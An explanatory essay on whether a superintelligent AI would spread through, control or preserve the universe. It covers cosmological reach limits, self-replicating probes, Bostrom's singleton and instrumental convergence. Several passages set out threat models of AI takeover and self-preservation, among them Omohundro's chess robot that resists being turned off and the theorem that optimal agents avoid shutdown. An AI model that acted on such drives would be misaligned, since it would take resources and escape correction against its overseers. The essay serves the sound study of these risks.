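# Whether an AI Would Control or Preserve the Universe

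## What does it mean for an AI to control or preserve the universe?

Since the late 1970s, a small number of physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that intelligence from Earth could eventually have effects on a cosmic scale. Most of them expect machines, or minds that run on machines, to spread through space. The strong form of the forecast is that people will build an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves, and that it will send machines to every galaxy, use the matter and energy there for its own purposes, and keep the universe from running down. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came close to this in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), where he wrote that within 300 years the whole universe could become intelligent and "be able to manipulate everything according to its will". He said this would require some way around the speed of light, and he called that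 part conjecture.

The forecast bundles together five claims:

1. Reach: an AI, or machines that it sends, could travel to distant galaxies.
2. Occupation: it would actually go, and would settle there and use what it found.
3. Control: one agent, or one set of values, would govern what happens across the occupied region.
4. Preservation: it would keep the universe, or something in the universe, from decay.
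5. Stewardship: it ought to look after the universe, for the universe's own sake or for the sake of others.

A machine must reach a galaxy to occupy it, but a civilisation able to cross between galaxies might send a few telescopes and otherwise stay at home. Settlers might fill a thousand galaxies without anyone controlling them all, and a single ruler might use up its stars as fast as it could instead of preserving them. Preservation might need hardly any territory, if the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) was right in *Time without end* that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy. The strong form requires reach, occupation, control and preservation together, so it is less probable than any one of them. If someone gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

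Writers on preservation have also meant different things by it. Dyson mostly meant preserving life and its memories. He also wondered whether, if the universe were heading for collapse, intelligence could redirect energy on a cosmic scale and break it open so that part of it expanded forever, but he did not know. Kurzweil speaks of preserving information, and regards death as a tragedy because a person's information is lost with it. Neither aim protects the stars and planets that already exist. For example, an AI that took Jupiter apart to build a larger archive would be destroying a planet to preserve information.

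### Two senses of "expected"

To expect something of an AI can mean predicting that it will do it or holding that it should. People expect rain in the first sense and expect a lodger to pay the rent in the second. A dry evening shows that the prediction of rain was wrong, but a lodger who doesn't pay still should have. Reach, occupation, control and preservation are predictions about what an AI would do, and physics, the theory of goals and observations of the sky all bear on them. Stewardship is a duty, and observation can't establish whether an AI has it. Facts do limit duties in one respect, because nobody has a duty to stop the stars from burning out if nobody can. Otherwise the prediction and the duty are separate questions, so an AI might be almost certain to take the galaxies and have no right to do so.

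An AI may not be the kind of thing that can have duties, but its makers can, so "an AI ought to guard the universe" may be a claim about what people ought to build.

The two senses are easy to confuse. In the interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) was asked whether the expansion of intelligence is an end in itself. He predicted that intelligence will saturate the matter and energy "in our area of the universe", and added that one could call this an end in itself. But the fact that something will happen is not a reason to want it.

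Dyson mixed facts and values on purpose. He argued that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe without including the effects of life and intelligence, or work out those effects without asking what intelligent beings value. Although he seems right about that, his argument establishes less than it appears to, because a forecaster has to know what an agent wants but does not have to approve of it.

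### The basic concepts

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good noticed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. The usual word today is superintelligence, which means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

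A superintelligence's actions would depend on its goals. A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something that it wants only as a means. A chemist whose final goal is to cure a disease wants a laboratory only as a means to the cure. Similarly, an AI could settle the galaxies without caring about space itself. If its final goal were to compute as many digits of pi as possible, it would want stars as fuel.

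The usual proposal for spreading through a galaxy is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Nobody has built one. Its appeal is that the maker has to build only the first probe, and the number then doubles with each generation. If every probe lands on an asteroid and uses the material there to make two more, the thirty-seventh generation numbers about 137 billion, more than one for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

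On arrival, machines could surround a star with a swarm of collectors. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. A swarm would catch much more. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article on the astronomer Lacki's work, describes such a swarm as a very large number of separate elements whose orbits tilt at many angles. The tilts matter because a star shines in all directions, and a flat ring would miss most of the light.

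The standard concept for control is the singleton, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as who gets which territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, so all advanced cultures would count as a singleton if they came to hold fundamentally the same values, even with nobody in command. A singleton also doesn't have to run everything. A machine might only guarantee security, so quietly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

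Bostrom's definition becomes more demanding once there is space travel. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach. But many singletons could exist in one universe, as long as they were too far apart to affect each other.

They could be that far apart because space expands. The distances between galaxies are growing, except within groups held together by gravity, and the growth is speeding up. Telescopes can show galaxies that no signal sent today will ever reach, because the light now arriving from them left billions of years ago, when they were much closer. Light that leaves now from beyond the cosmological event horizon, roughly 16 billion light-years away, will never reach Earth. The universe continues past that horizon, perhaps without end.

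As far as anyone knows, nothing carries matter or information faster than light, and Kurzweil concedes that nobody has convincingly shown otherwise. An AI that starts from Earth therefore could not control or preserve the entire universe. It could at most affect the "affectable universe", the part that something leaving now at the speed of light could ever reach. Whether it would reach, occupy, control or preserve any of that part is an open question.

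### Who claimed what

Dyson gave the subject its first serious treatment in a physics journal. He complained that the few existing papers on the end of the universe had an apologetic or joking tone, and he set out to treat the remote future as seriously as cosmologists had come to treat the first three minutes. His paper is mainly about preserving life, but it ends by defending the possibility that life and intelligence will succeed in "molding this universe of ours to their own purposes", which is a partial claim of control. Dyson imagined many societies rather than a single ruler. They would exchange radio messages between galaxies, and relay stations could eventually bring every society into contact with every other. That was reasonable in the model he used, in which the horizon keeps growing and new galaxies keep coming into view. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating,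 which means that most of those societies would permanently lose contact.

Dyson's best-known sentence on the subject is a question from his book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988): "What will mind choose to do when it informs and controls the universe?" "Mind" here covers whatever life turns into, not only AI. Dyson takes its control for granted and asks about its goals. He thought nobody could hope to answer the question. In a passage on the quotations page *Freeman Dyson on human potential*, he says people can no more expect to understand such a mind than a monarch butterfly can understand them. He still offered a guess, according to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* He drew on the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who had imagined a cosmic mind as an artist whose works are whole universes, but Dyson expected it to be a scientist, endlessly in search of knowledge.

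The cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler went much further. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, summarises their view that intelligence that began with humans will expand until "a cohesive mind" inhabits the entire accessible universe and manipulates events at every scale. This view combines reach, occupation and control, and adds an unusual kind of preservation. Barrow and Tipler assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. As it collapses it heats up, and the mind, by now perhaps a pattern in the background radiation, thinks faster. They calculated that if the remaining time is repeatedly halved, the mind could do more computation in each interval than in the one before. The intervals add up to a finite time (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), but the computation adds up to infinity, so the mind would never experience an end. It would have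 enough capacity to recreate every moment of the past and, on Tipler's account, every creature that ever lived.

In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler presented the central claims of Judeo-Christian theology as straightforward deductions from the laws of physics. His argument requires the universe to eventually collapse. Dyson had already concluded, contrary to Tipler, that no form of life could fit an infinite experience into a collapsing universe. Observations also now make such a collapse look unlikely. Prospect's *The science of eternity* describes the big crunch as out of favour, with forecasts of endless expansion in its place.

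Moravec called the Barrow and Tipler cosmology consistent with his own, which is odd, because six years earlier he had described something quite different. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he expected robots to take over space exploration, since human bodies suit it so poorly, and to turn the inhabited part of the universe into one vast computer. This computer might be used to run simulations. He estimated that if every hundred atoms in the solar system stored one bit, the solar system alone could hold simulations of 10³⁰ cities, each with a million human-scale people. He claims reach and occupation but not control, because nobody governs this cyberspace. Its minds trade discoveries for memory and computing time, and some grow, while those with too little to trade shrink and disappear.

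Kurzweil made the boldest claims about speed. He expected intelligence to saturate the solar system in the 22nd century and then move outward. He arrived at 300 years for the whole universe by extrapolating the growth of computing capacity. At a thousandfold or more per decade, capacity would grow by a factor of at least 10⁹⁰ in thirty decades, and 10⁹⁰ is also an estimate of the number of bits in the universe. This calculation doesn't account for travel, so the figure depends entirely on wormholes or some other shortcut to distant matter. His 2005 book was more cautious about such a shortcut, but it still concluded that "dumb" matter everywhere will wake up, with the speed of light affecting only how quickly. That conclusion does not follow in an expanding universe, where the speed of light determines whether anything from Earth can reach most galaxies at all. Kurzweil also claimed that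 intelligence as a whole would control the universe, but left open whether that would mean one being or many.

On control, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought this more likely than not. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies, including AI, that might give one party a decisive lead. Once in place, a singleton might last forever. He did not assume that it would be good, and he warned that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle come to use. This claim is more modest than Kurzweil's, because it covers only what is accessible and does not say that anyone will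 collect it. Bostrom has connected it with the moral argument that leaving such resources unused wastes an astronomical amount of value.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that whether life fills the cosmos and thrives there for billions of years or longer depends on what people decide today. He also leaves open who or what would be in control. His twelve scenarios for the aftermath of advanced AI include a benevolent dictator, a "protector god" that steps in only to prevent disasters, and a decentralised society with no single superintelligence in charge. In another, people give up advanced technology after a catastrophe, return to pre-industrial life, and never leave Earth.

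## How much of the universe could an AI reach?

An AI that left Earth at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away, if space keeps expanding as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The sphere of that radius is called the affectable universe. It contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that telescopes could in principle see. A slower machine would reach far fewer. The limit also depends on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that makes its expansion speed up. Some evidence since 2024 suggests that dark energy is weakening.

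### Where the limit comes from

Cosmologists describe the expansion with the scale factor, written a(t), which is the size of space at time t compared with its size today. It equals 1 now, and when it reaches 2, distant galaxies will be twice as far from Earth. Atoms, planets and galaxies don't grow, because the forces inside them hold them together.

Comoving distance is the actual distance divided by the scale factor a(t), which removes the effect of the universe's expansion. A galaxy that is 10 billion light-years away now will always have a comoving distance of 10 billion light-years, however far expansion carries it.

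On this map, light slows down. In a short time dt it crosses a stretch of real space of length c dt, where c is the speed of light. If a has grown to 2 by then, that stretch is only half as long on the map. In general light covers c dt/a(t), and adding up all the stretches from now on gives the farthest point it can ever reach:

D = ∫ c/a(t) dt, from now to infinity

This sum can be finite even over infinite time. In the standard model, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years, so light will cover half as much of the map in each such period as in the one before. If that pattern had already set in, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and so on, never getting past a total of 17.3 billion light-years.

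The true figure is a little lower, because space is still expanding slightly faster, in proportion to its size, than it eventually will. The expansion rate H follows

H² = H₀² (0.308/a³ + 0.692)

where H₀ is today's rate, 1/(14.4 billion years). Matter makes up 0.308 of the energy in the universe today, and it thins out as space grows, which is why a³ appears under it. Dark energy makes up the other 0.692 and in this model never thins out. (Radiation is too weak to matter here.) Since dt = da/(aH), substituting x = 1/a gives

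D = (c/H₀) ∫ dx/√(0.308x³ + 0.692), from 0 to 1

The first factor is 14.4 billion light-years. The expression inside the integral is 1.00 today, when x = 1, and rises to 1.20 in the infinite future, when x = 0. Its average is about 1.146, so the product is 14.4 × 1.146 ≈ 16.5 billion light-years.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses these measurements and this result in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Light has had time to reach Earth from matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light-years away, so the affectable share of the observable universe is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%. Ord explains that light sent from Earth can reach some galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away, a distance people sometimes mistake for the limit because galaxies beyond it recede faster than light. The light soon enters regions of space that are themselves receding from Earth, so its distance from Earth also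 grows by more than a light-year per year.

Each year about three more galaxies move permanently out of reach, which shrinks the affectable universe by one part in five billion. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies now reachable out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%. He concludes that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved the chance of success by even one part in five billion. That holds only if nobody else is competing for the same galaxies.

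In about 150 billion years, it will be too late to set out for another group of galaxies. Light that leaves then will only ever cover about 6 million light-years, measured by today's distances, which is not enough to reach the next group. The Milky Way and the 54 galaxies that gravity binds to it will be isolated, and every other group will lose contact with its neighbours at around the same time. Anything already on its way could arrive well before then. At light speed, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies that are reachable today and 100 billion years to reach 99% of them, and stars will still be shining then.

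### Why one count says 20 billion galaxies and another 4 billion

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a figure of 4.13 billion. The two counts cover different kinds of galaxy and different volumes of space.

Ord started from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies, including small and faint ones, in each cube of space a million light-years across. He multiplied it by the whole volume that light could reach, got 17.5 billion, and rounded up to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only "bright" galaxies, and their figures imply a density less than half of Ord's. They also counted only galaxies within about 13.3 billion light-years, the range of a probe that leaves at 99% of light speed and then coasts. A sphere of that radius has just over half the volume of Ord's. Together,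 these two differences reduce the count to about a quarter of 17.5 billion, or roughly 4 billion.

The larger figure is an upper limit set by the speed of light, and the smaller one is the number of large targets a particular machine could reach. Neither measures how much an AI could use. The affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but Ord notes that 98% of its matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas between the galaxies that may be too thinly spread to collect.

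### How much speed matters

If a machine always moves at speed v relative to the galaxies around it, v replaces c in the integral, and the distance it can reach on the map shrinks in proportion. Volume scales with the cube of distance, so the share of the affectable universe it can reach is (v/c)³. That share is 12.5% at half the speed of light and 0.1% at a tenth.

| Speed | Reach at steady speed (billion light-years) | Share of affectable volume | Reach if coasting (billion light-years) |
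|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of c | 16.3 | 97% | 13.3 |
| 80% of c | 13.2 | 51% | 7.6 |
| 50% of c | 8.3 | 12.5% | 4.0 |
| 10% of c | 1.7 | 0.1% | – |

The last column comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, whose probes switch off after launch. Expansion saps the momentum of anything that drifts through space, and each time the scale factor doubles, a drifting probe loses half its momentum. A probe launched at half the speed of light ends up with only about half the range it would have had at a steady speed. (Their older measurements of the expansion explain a small part of the difference. With those numbers, light itself would reach only about 15.5 billion light-years.)

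To keep up its speed, a machine would have to burn fuel along the way, or stop in one galaxy after another and launch again. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models steady expansion of this kind. A civilisation, or an AI that has escaped its makers' control, releases self-replicating probes in all directions. The probes collect thin gas as they fly and use it as fuel and as material for more probes, so the shell they form doesn't thin out as it grows. After a delay, machines behind the shell take over the local matter. The result is a sphere that grows at a steady speed. Several spheres growing at once look much like bubbles in boiling water, so Olson could use equations that physicists had already worked out for bubbles in the early universe. The model needs only three inputs: how often expanders appear, how fast they spread, and how long they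 take to transform a region after arriving. In Olson's scenarios, expanders turn between 1% and 5% of the universe's matter into radiation, which would slightly change the expansion of space.

Olson suggests that a drive powered by a microscopic black hole might keep a probe at speed, but he acknowledges that his model would need heavy revision if steady travel or self-replication turned out to be impossible. The model shows what would follow from steady expansion, but it is not evidence that anyone could achieve it.

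Rivals could also reduce an AI's reach. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), Olson assumes that whoever gets to a galaxy first keeps it. Suppose people saw another civilisation just starting to expand 3 billion light-years away, and set out at once at the same speed. By his formula, they would get about 35% of the volume they could have had alone if both travelled at half the speed of light, and about 6% at 90% of light speed. A fast rival leaves less because it follows close behind its own light, and has already covered most of the distance by the time anyone sees it. Astronomers have found no such civilisation.

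### Launching to every galaxy in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that a civilisation with the resources of one star could launch probes to every galaxy within range. They did not claim that anyone will. Since the technology doesn't exist, they assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

Their plan starts with the replicator, the part that has to arrive in working order, land on an asteroid, and build everything else. They gave it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Something that light could plausibly build much larger things, since an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. The data would also take up little room. One gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could in theory hold about all of the world's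 data as of 2013 plus a complete record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Their upper limit for the replicator's mass was 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

Braking is the expensive part. A launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe has to carry whatever it uses to stop. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the relativistic rocket equation gives the ratio of the mass at the start to the mass at the end:

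m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/u) · artanh(v/c)]

A rocket driven by nuclear fission has an estimated exhaust speed of about 4% of light speed. To stop from half the speed of light, it needs a million times the mass of its payload, or about 30 tonnes for a 30-gram payload. Fusion and antimatter rockets have faster exhausts and can stop from higher speeds. The lightest option has no main rocket and relies on the expansion of space to slow the probe on its way to the most distant galaxies.

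At a large fraction of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a probe could survive a collision with the energy of a grenade blast and could fold down to a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. Using estimates of intergalactic dust, it calculates that about 31 probes must leave at 99% of light speed for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and rounds this up to 40. At the lower speeds it considers, two are enough.

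The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors, made by taking the planet Mercury apart. Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels would power machines that mine the planet and send material into orbit, where it would be made into more collectors. Those would beam back energy for more mining. Even if each batch of rock took five years to become working collectors, the growth would be exponential, and the whole planet would be dismantled in 31 years. Magnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes.

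| How the probe brakes | Launch speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies targeted | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No main rocket | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes |

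The six hours in the title are how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy for the fusion design. Probes would be launched directly at every galaxy from one site, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined settlers spreading from star to star. Each probe that arrived would build a new swarm and send smaller probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach every star.

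The 30-gram figure doesn't matter much. With a 500-tonne replicator, about 17 million times heavier, the launches take between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output instead of minutes or hours, which is still negligible on a cosmic timescale.

The result is much more sensitive to the rockets and the dust, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge, because both have exponential effects. If the fission exhaust were a quarter slower, the mass ratio would rise from a million to a hundred million. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, each of the farthest galaxies would need 31¹⁰ probes at 99% of light speed, or nearly a million billion, instead of 31. Armstrong and Sandberg say that leaving the Milky Way's own group of galaxies would then become problematic. That seems too pessimistic for their slower designs. Where fewer than two probes are enough now, ten times the dust would raise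 the number to at most 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, which the swarm could launch within months.

"Eternity in Six Hours" is probably too optimistic about whether a machine would survive the journey. It says that distant galaxies are as easy to reach as near ones, apart from a longer coasting phase, but that phase lasts billions of years. A 30-gram machine far from any star has almost no energy to repair itself, and the paper's calculation covers only fatal collisions, not slow decay. Travelling in shorter hops would help, because a machine would then need to last only the millions of years between one group of galaxies and the next, though it would have to stop and rebuild many times.

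### What exists today

As of 2026, nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Only living things can do that. Some desktop 3D printers can make many of their own plastic parts, but people still have to supply the motors and chips and assemble the machine.

The engineer Alex Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, nevertheless calls self-replicating machinery a near-term capability and expects practical interstellar propulsion within half a century. He advocates self-replication and works at a research centre devoted to it. He bases his case on what a factory could make from local materials, such as a simple nuclear reactor built from lunar minerals, rather than on a working replicator. Ellery also doubts that today's language models could run a self-replicating probe, because they have no experience of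 sensing and acting in the physical world. He would combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods.

Industry in space has barely begun. NASA's MOXIE experiment on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023. No mission has yet smelted metal on the Moon or an asteroid. The fastest spacecraft, the Parker Solar Probe, reached 192 kilometres per second (0.064% of the speed of light) in December 2024 by falling towards the Sun. Even if it kept that speed, it would not escape the Milky Way, which requires about 0.2% of the speed of light.

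This gap matters a lot for Kurzweil's dates but very little for the ultimate limit. If building the first working replicator takes 100,000 years, about 0.002% of the galaxies now reachable will be out of reach by then. But if some obstacle makes long-lived replicators impossible, an AI might never leave our galaxy, however many others lie within the horizon.

### If dark energy is not constant

The figure of 16.5 billion light-years is based on the assumption that the density of dark energy never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy's behavior with a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w = −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of that value.

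Doubts have grown since then. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, uses the way galaxies cluster to measure how fast space expanded at different times. The DESI team's first-year results, published in April 2024, already contained hints that dark energy is weakening. In March 2025 the team published results from a larger sample of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. These results fit a constant on their own, but when the team combined them with measurements of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, weakening dark energy fit better, with w today around −0.8. The strength of the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 the year before. Physicists normally require five to claim a discovery. Later in 2025 the Dark Energy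 Survey team recalibrated the catalogue behind the highest figure, which lowered that figure from 4.2 to 3.2. The evidence is good enough to take seriously, but small errors in the catalogues might still account for much of it.

If w were slightly higher and stayed at −0.8 forever, with today's other numbers the same, the integral would be about 24 billion light-years instead of 16.5 billion, and the reachable volume would nearly triple.

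There would still be a limit in that case. Once dark energy with a fixed w above −1 dominates the universe, the scale factor grows as tⁿ, where n = 2/(3(1 + w)). The comoving distance light can still travel is proportional to the sum of c/tⁿ over all future time. This sum is finite only if n is greater than 1, so w must be below −1/3, which is also the condition for the expansion to keep accelerating. If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, or if dark energy faded completely, light could eventually reach any galaxy.

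An AI might gain less from this than it seems. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed by the time the AI arrived, leaving scattered particles that would take more energy to collect than they could supply. In an endless universe, the AI would also eventually meet other civilisations, however rare they are, and they would block its expansion in every direction.

If w were below −1 and stayed there, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms, all within a finite time. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. An AI would then have a good reason to act quickly, because it would have limited time to use whatever it could reach.

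The DESI results can't settle which of these futures is coming, because they describe how space expanded over roughly the past 11 billion years, while an AI's reach depends on all the time still to come. Even if dark energy is weakening now, it might later level off, fade to nothing, or turn negative and make the universe collapse. In a collapse, galaxies would draw closer and become easier to reach, but there would be less time to travel. If the universe stayed near its present size for 20 billion years and then collapsed quickly, light could cross a little over 20 billion light-years, measured at today's distances, which is more than the standard model allows. If the collapse came after only 10 billion years, light could cross little more than 10 billion light-years, and the machines that had travelled farthest would have almost no time left to use what they found.

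## Why would an AI want the resources of the universe?

An AI that could cross intergalactic space would still need a reason to do so. The usual reason given is that matter and energy are useful for almost any final goal. According to this idea, called the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the idea well known. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will resist. It would play better with more computing power, so it will try to break into other machines. He argues more generally that almost every goal is easier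 to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that most resources are in space, so AI systems would want to explore it and to reach each region first.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return without any drive to do so. They do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes an argument that comes down to five premises:

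1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not have modest or humane ones.
2. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into whatever serves its goal, such as computers, factories or defences.
3. More resources would therefore make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.
4. Self-replicating probes would make distant resources cheap.
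5. A superintelligence would recognise all this, and if it were a singleton, nobody could stop it.

He concludes that such an AI would probably send probes in every direction and keep spreading until the expansion of space put the remaining matter out of reach.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An AI's final goal might rule out certain technologies, or the AI might arrive after others have taken everything. It might also avoid inventions that could help rebels if its rule became unstable.

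### An AI that cares only about its home planet

Bostrom thinks that even a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet, would go to the Andromeda galaxy for more matter. It could use the matter to build computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also take less effort, so the process might never end.

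Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that the benefit of expansion falls to zero at distances from which no signal could ever return. Within that distance, Bostrom's case depends on expansion having almost no drawbacks. Besides the resources needed to build a probe, there is the risk that a self-replicating machine might copy itself wrongly and its descendants might return as enemies. An AI that cares about a single planet has to consider whether the planet would be safer with or without those machines.

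### Which goals favour expansion

How much an AI would gain from expansion depends on how its goal values additional resources. Suppose an AI controls one star, which will shine for another five billion years, and is considering Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-rocket plan. The plan uses six hours of a star's output to launch probes at 762 million galaxies. That is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ of the star's remaining output. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI could gain 7.6 × 10¹⁹ stars. The table shows how likely the plan must be to work for launching to be better than not launching, if a failed launch wastes only the energy.

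| Goal | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, ever | 2 in 10³³ |
| Paperclips whose value levels off | 1 in 70 billion |
| 32 paperclips, and the AI is certain it has made them | No chance is enough |
| 32 paperclips, and the AI has a slight doubt | Any chance is enough |
| As many paperclips as possible within 100 years | No chance is enough |

In the top row, value is proportional to resources. Launching would use 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ stars' worth of resources and could gain the AI 7.6 × 10¹⁹ stars, so it should launch even if the plan is almost certain to fail.

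Even an AI whose goal levels off can have reason to seek more resources. Suppose the value of x units of resources is 1 − e⁻ˣ, and the home star supplies 100 units. The AI already has all but e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of the value it could ever get. But six hours of starlight are also worth almost nothing to it. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain from launching is p × e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the loss is 100 × 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ × e⁻¹⁰⁰. The factor e⁻¹⁰⁰ cancels, so launching is worthwhile if p is more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

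Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once the AI is certain that it has made them, more resources can't help, and it has no preference between expanding and doing nothing. But if it sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it miscounted or that one clip is defective, it could check again, then build better instruments and check once more. Further checks can add at most a billionth to its chance of success, but it has no other use for the resources, so even that gain is worth pursuing.

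Any danger or penalty larger than the doubt would stop this revival. If expansion carried a one-in-a-hundred-million risk that a faulty probe would come back and destroy the paperclips, the AI would be risking ten times as much as it could gain. Its designers could get the same effect by making it value leaving other matter alone, even at a millionth of the weight it gives paperclips. An AI whose goal levels off would be equally cautious about losing what it has, but it would worry just as much about outside threats, which is a reason to build Bostrom's defences. Nobody knows whether expansion or outside threats would be the greater danger.

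A deadline would limit an AI's expansion more reliably. In 100 years nothing can travel more than 100 light-years, and the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. The AI might still rush to strip the solar system of resources. After the deadline, it would be too late to correct a mistake, so doubts about whether it had succeeded would not give the AI a reason to resume work unless it also doubted that the deadline had passed.

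Discounting could limit how far an AI expands. Bostrom argues that an agent that values later resources less would still keep expanding, because it would discount the resources a future probe uses as well as those it gains. He sets aside a constant factor for the delay between launch and arrival, but that factor is enormous between galaxies. At a discount rate of only 0.01% a year, something gained after 2.5 million years, roughly the minimum travel time to Andromeda, keeps less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸ of its value. After that delay, all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would be worth less than one atom today. An AI with that discount rate might fill much of the Milky Way, but it would have no reason to set out for Andromeda.

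### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the thesis. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action sets the odds of the next state, and each state gives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

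They defined the power of a state as how well an agent that starts there could do, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best total reward available from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting there, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of ½, the average reward. If the agent can instead choose between two places to stay, the state has a power of about ⅔, because the better of two random rewards averages ⅔.

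The theorem is about counting. For example, an agent at a fork might be able to go left to one final state or right to either of two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so going right is optimal more often. The general proof swaps rewards between matching states. If the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, then every set of rewards that makes going left optimal has a swapped set that makes going right optimal, so going left can never be optimal for a majority of the sets.

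Being switched off is usually a single final state, while an agent that stays on can end up in many others, so an optimal agent avoids being switched off for most sets of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, it would avoid the ghosts under most scoring rules, including rules completely unlike the real one.

The proof covers agents that act optimally and can see everything relevant about a finite world. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over endless time, with no preference for earlier rewards. Most importantly, the claim about "most" reward functions counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards at random from these rearrangements, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove,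 that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The model gives weaker support to the idea that an AI would expand into the universe than the word "power" suggests. If an agent can choose freely among n places to stay, with random rewards between 0 and 1, its power is n/(n + 1). Its power is 0.999 with a thousand choices and 0.999999 with a million, so an agent that already has a solar system may have little power left to gain. The theorem also gives the agent little reason to hurry, since a year's delay puts few galaxies out of reach.

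### Useful does not mean wanted without limit

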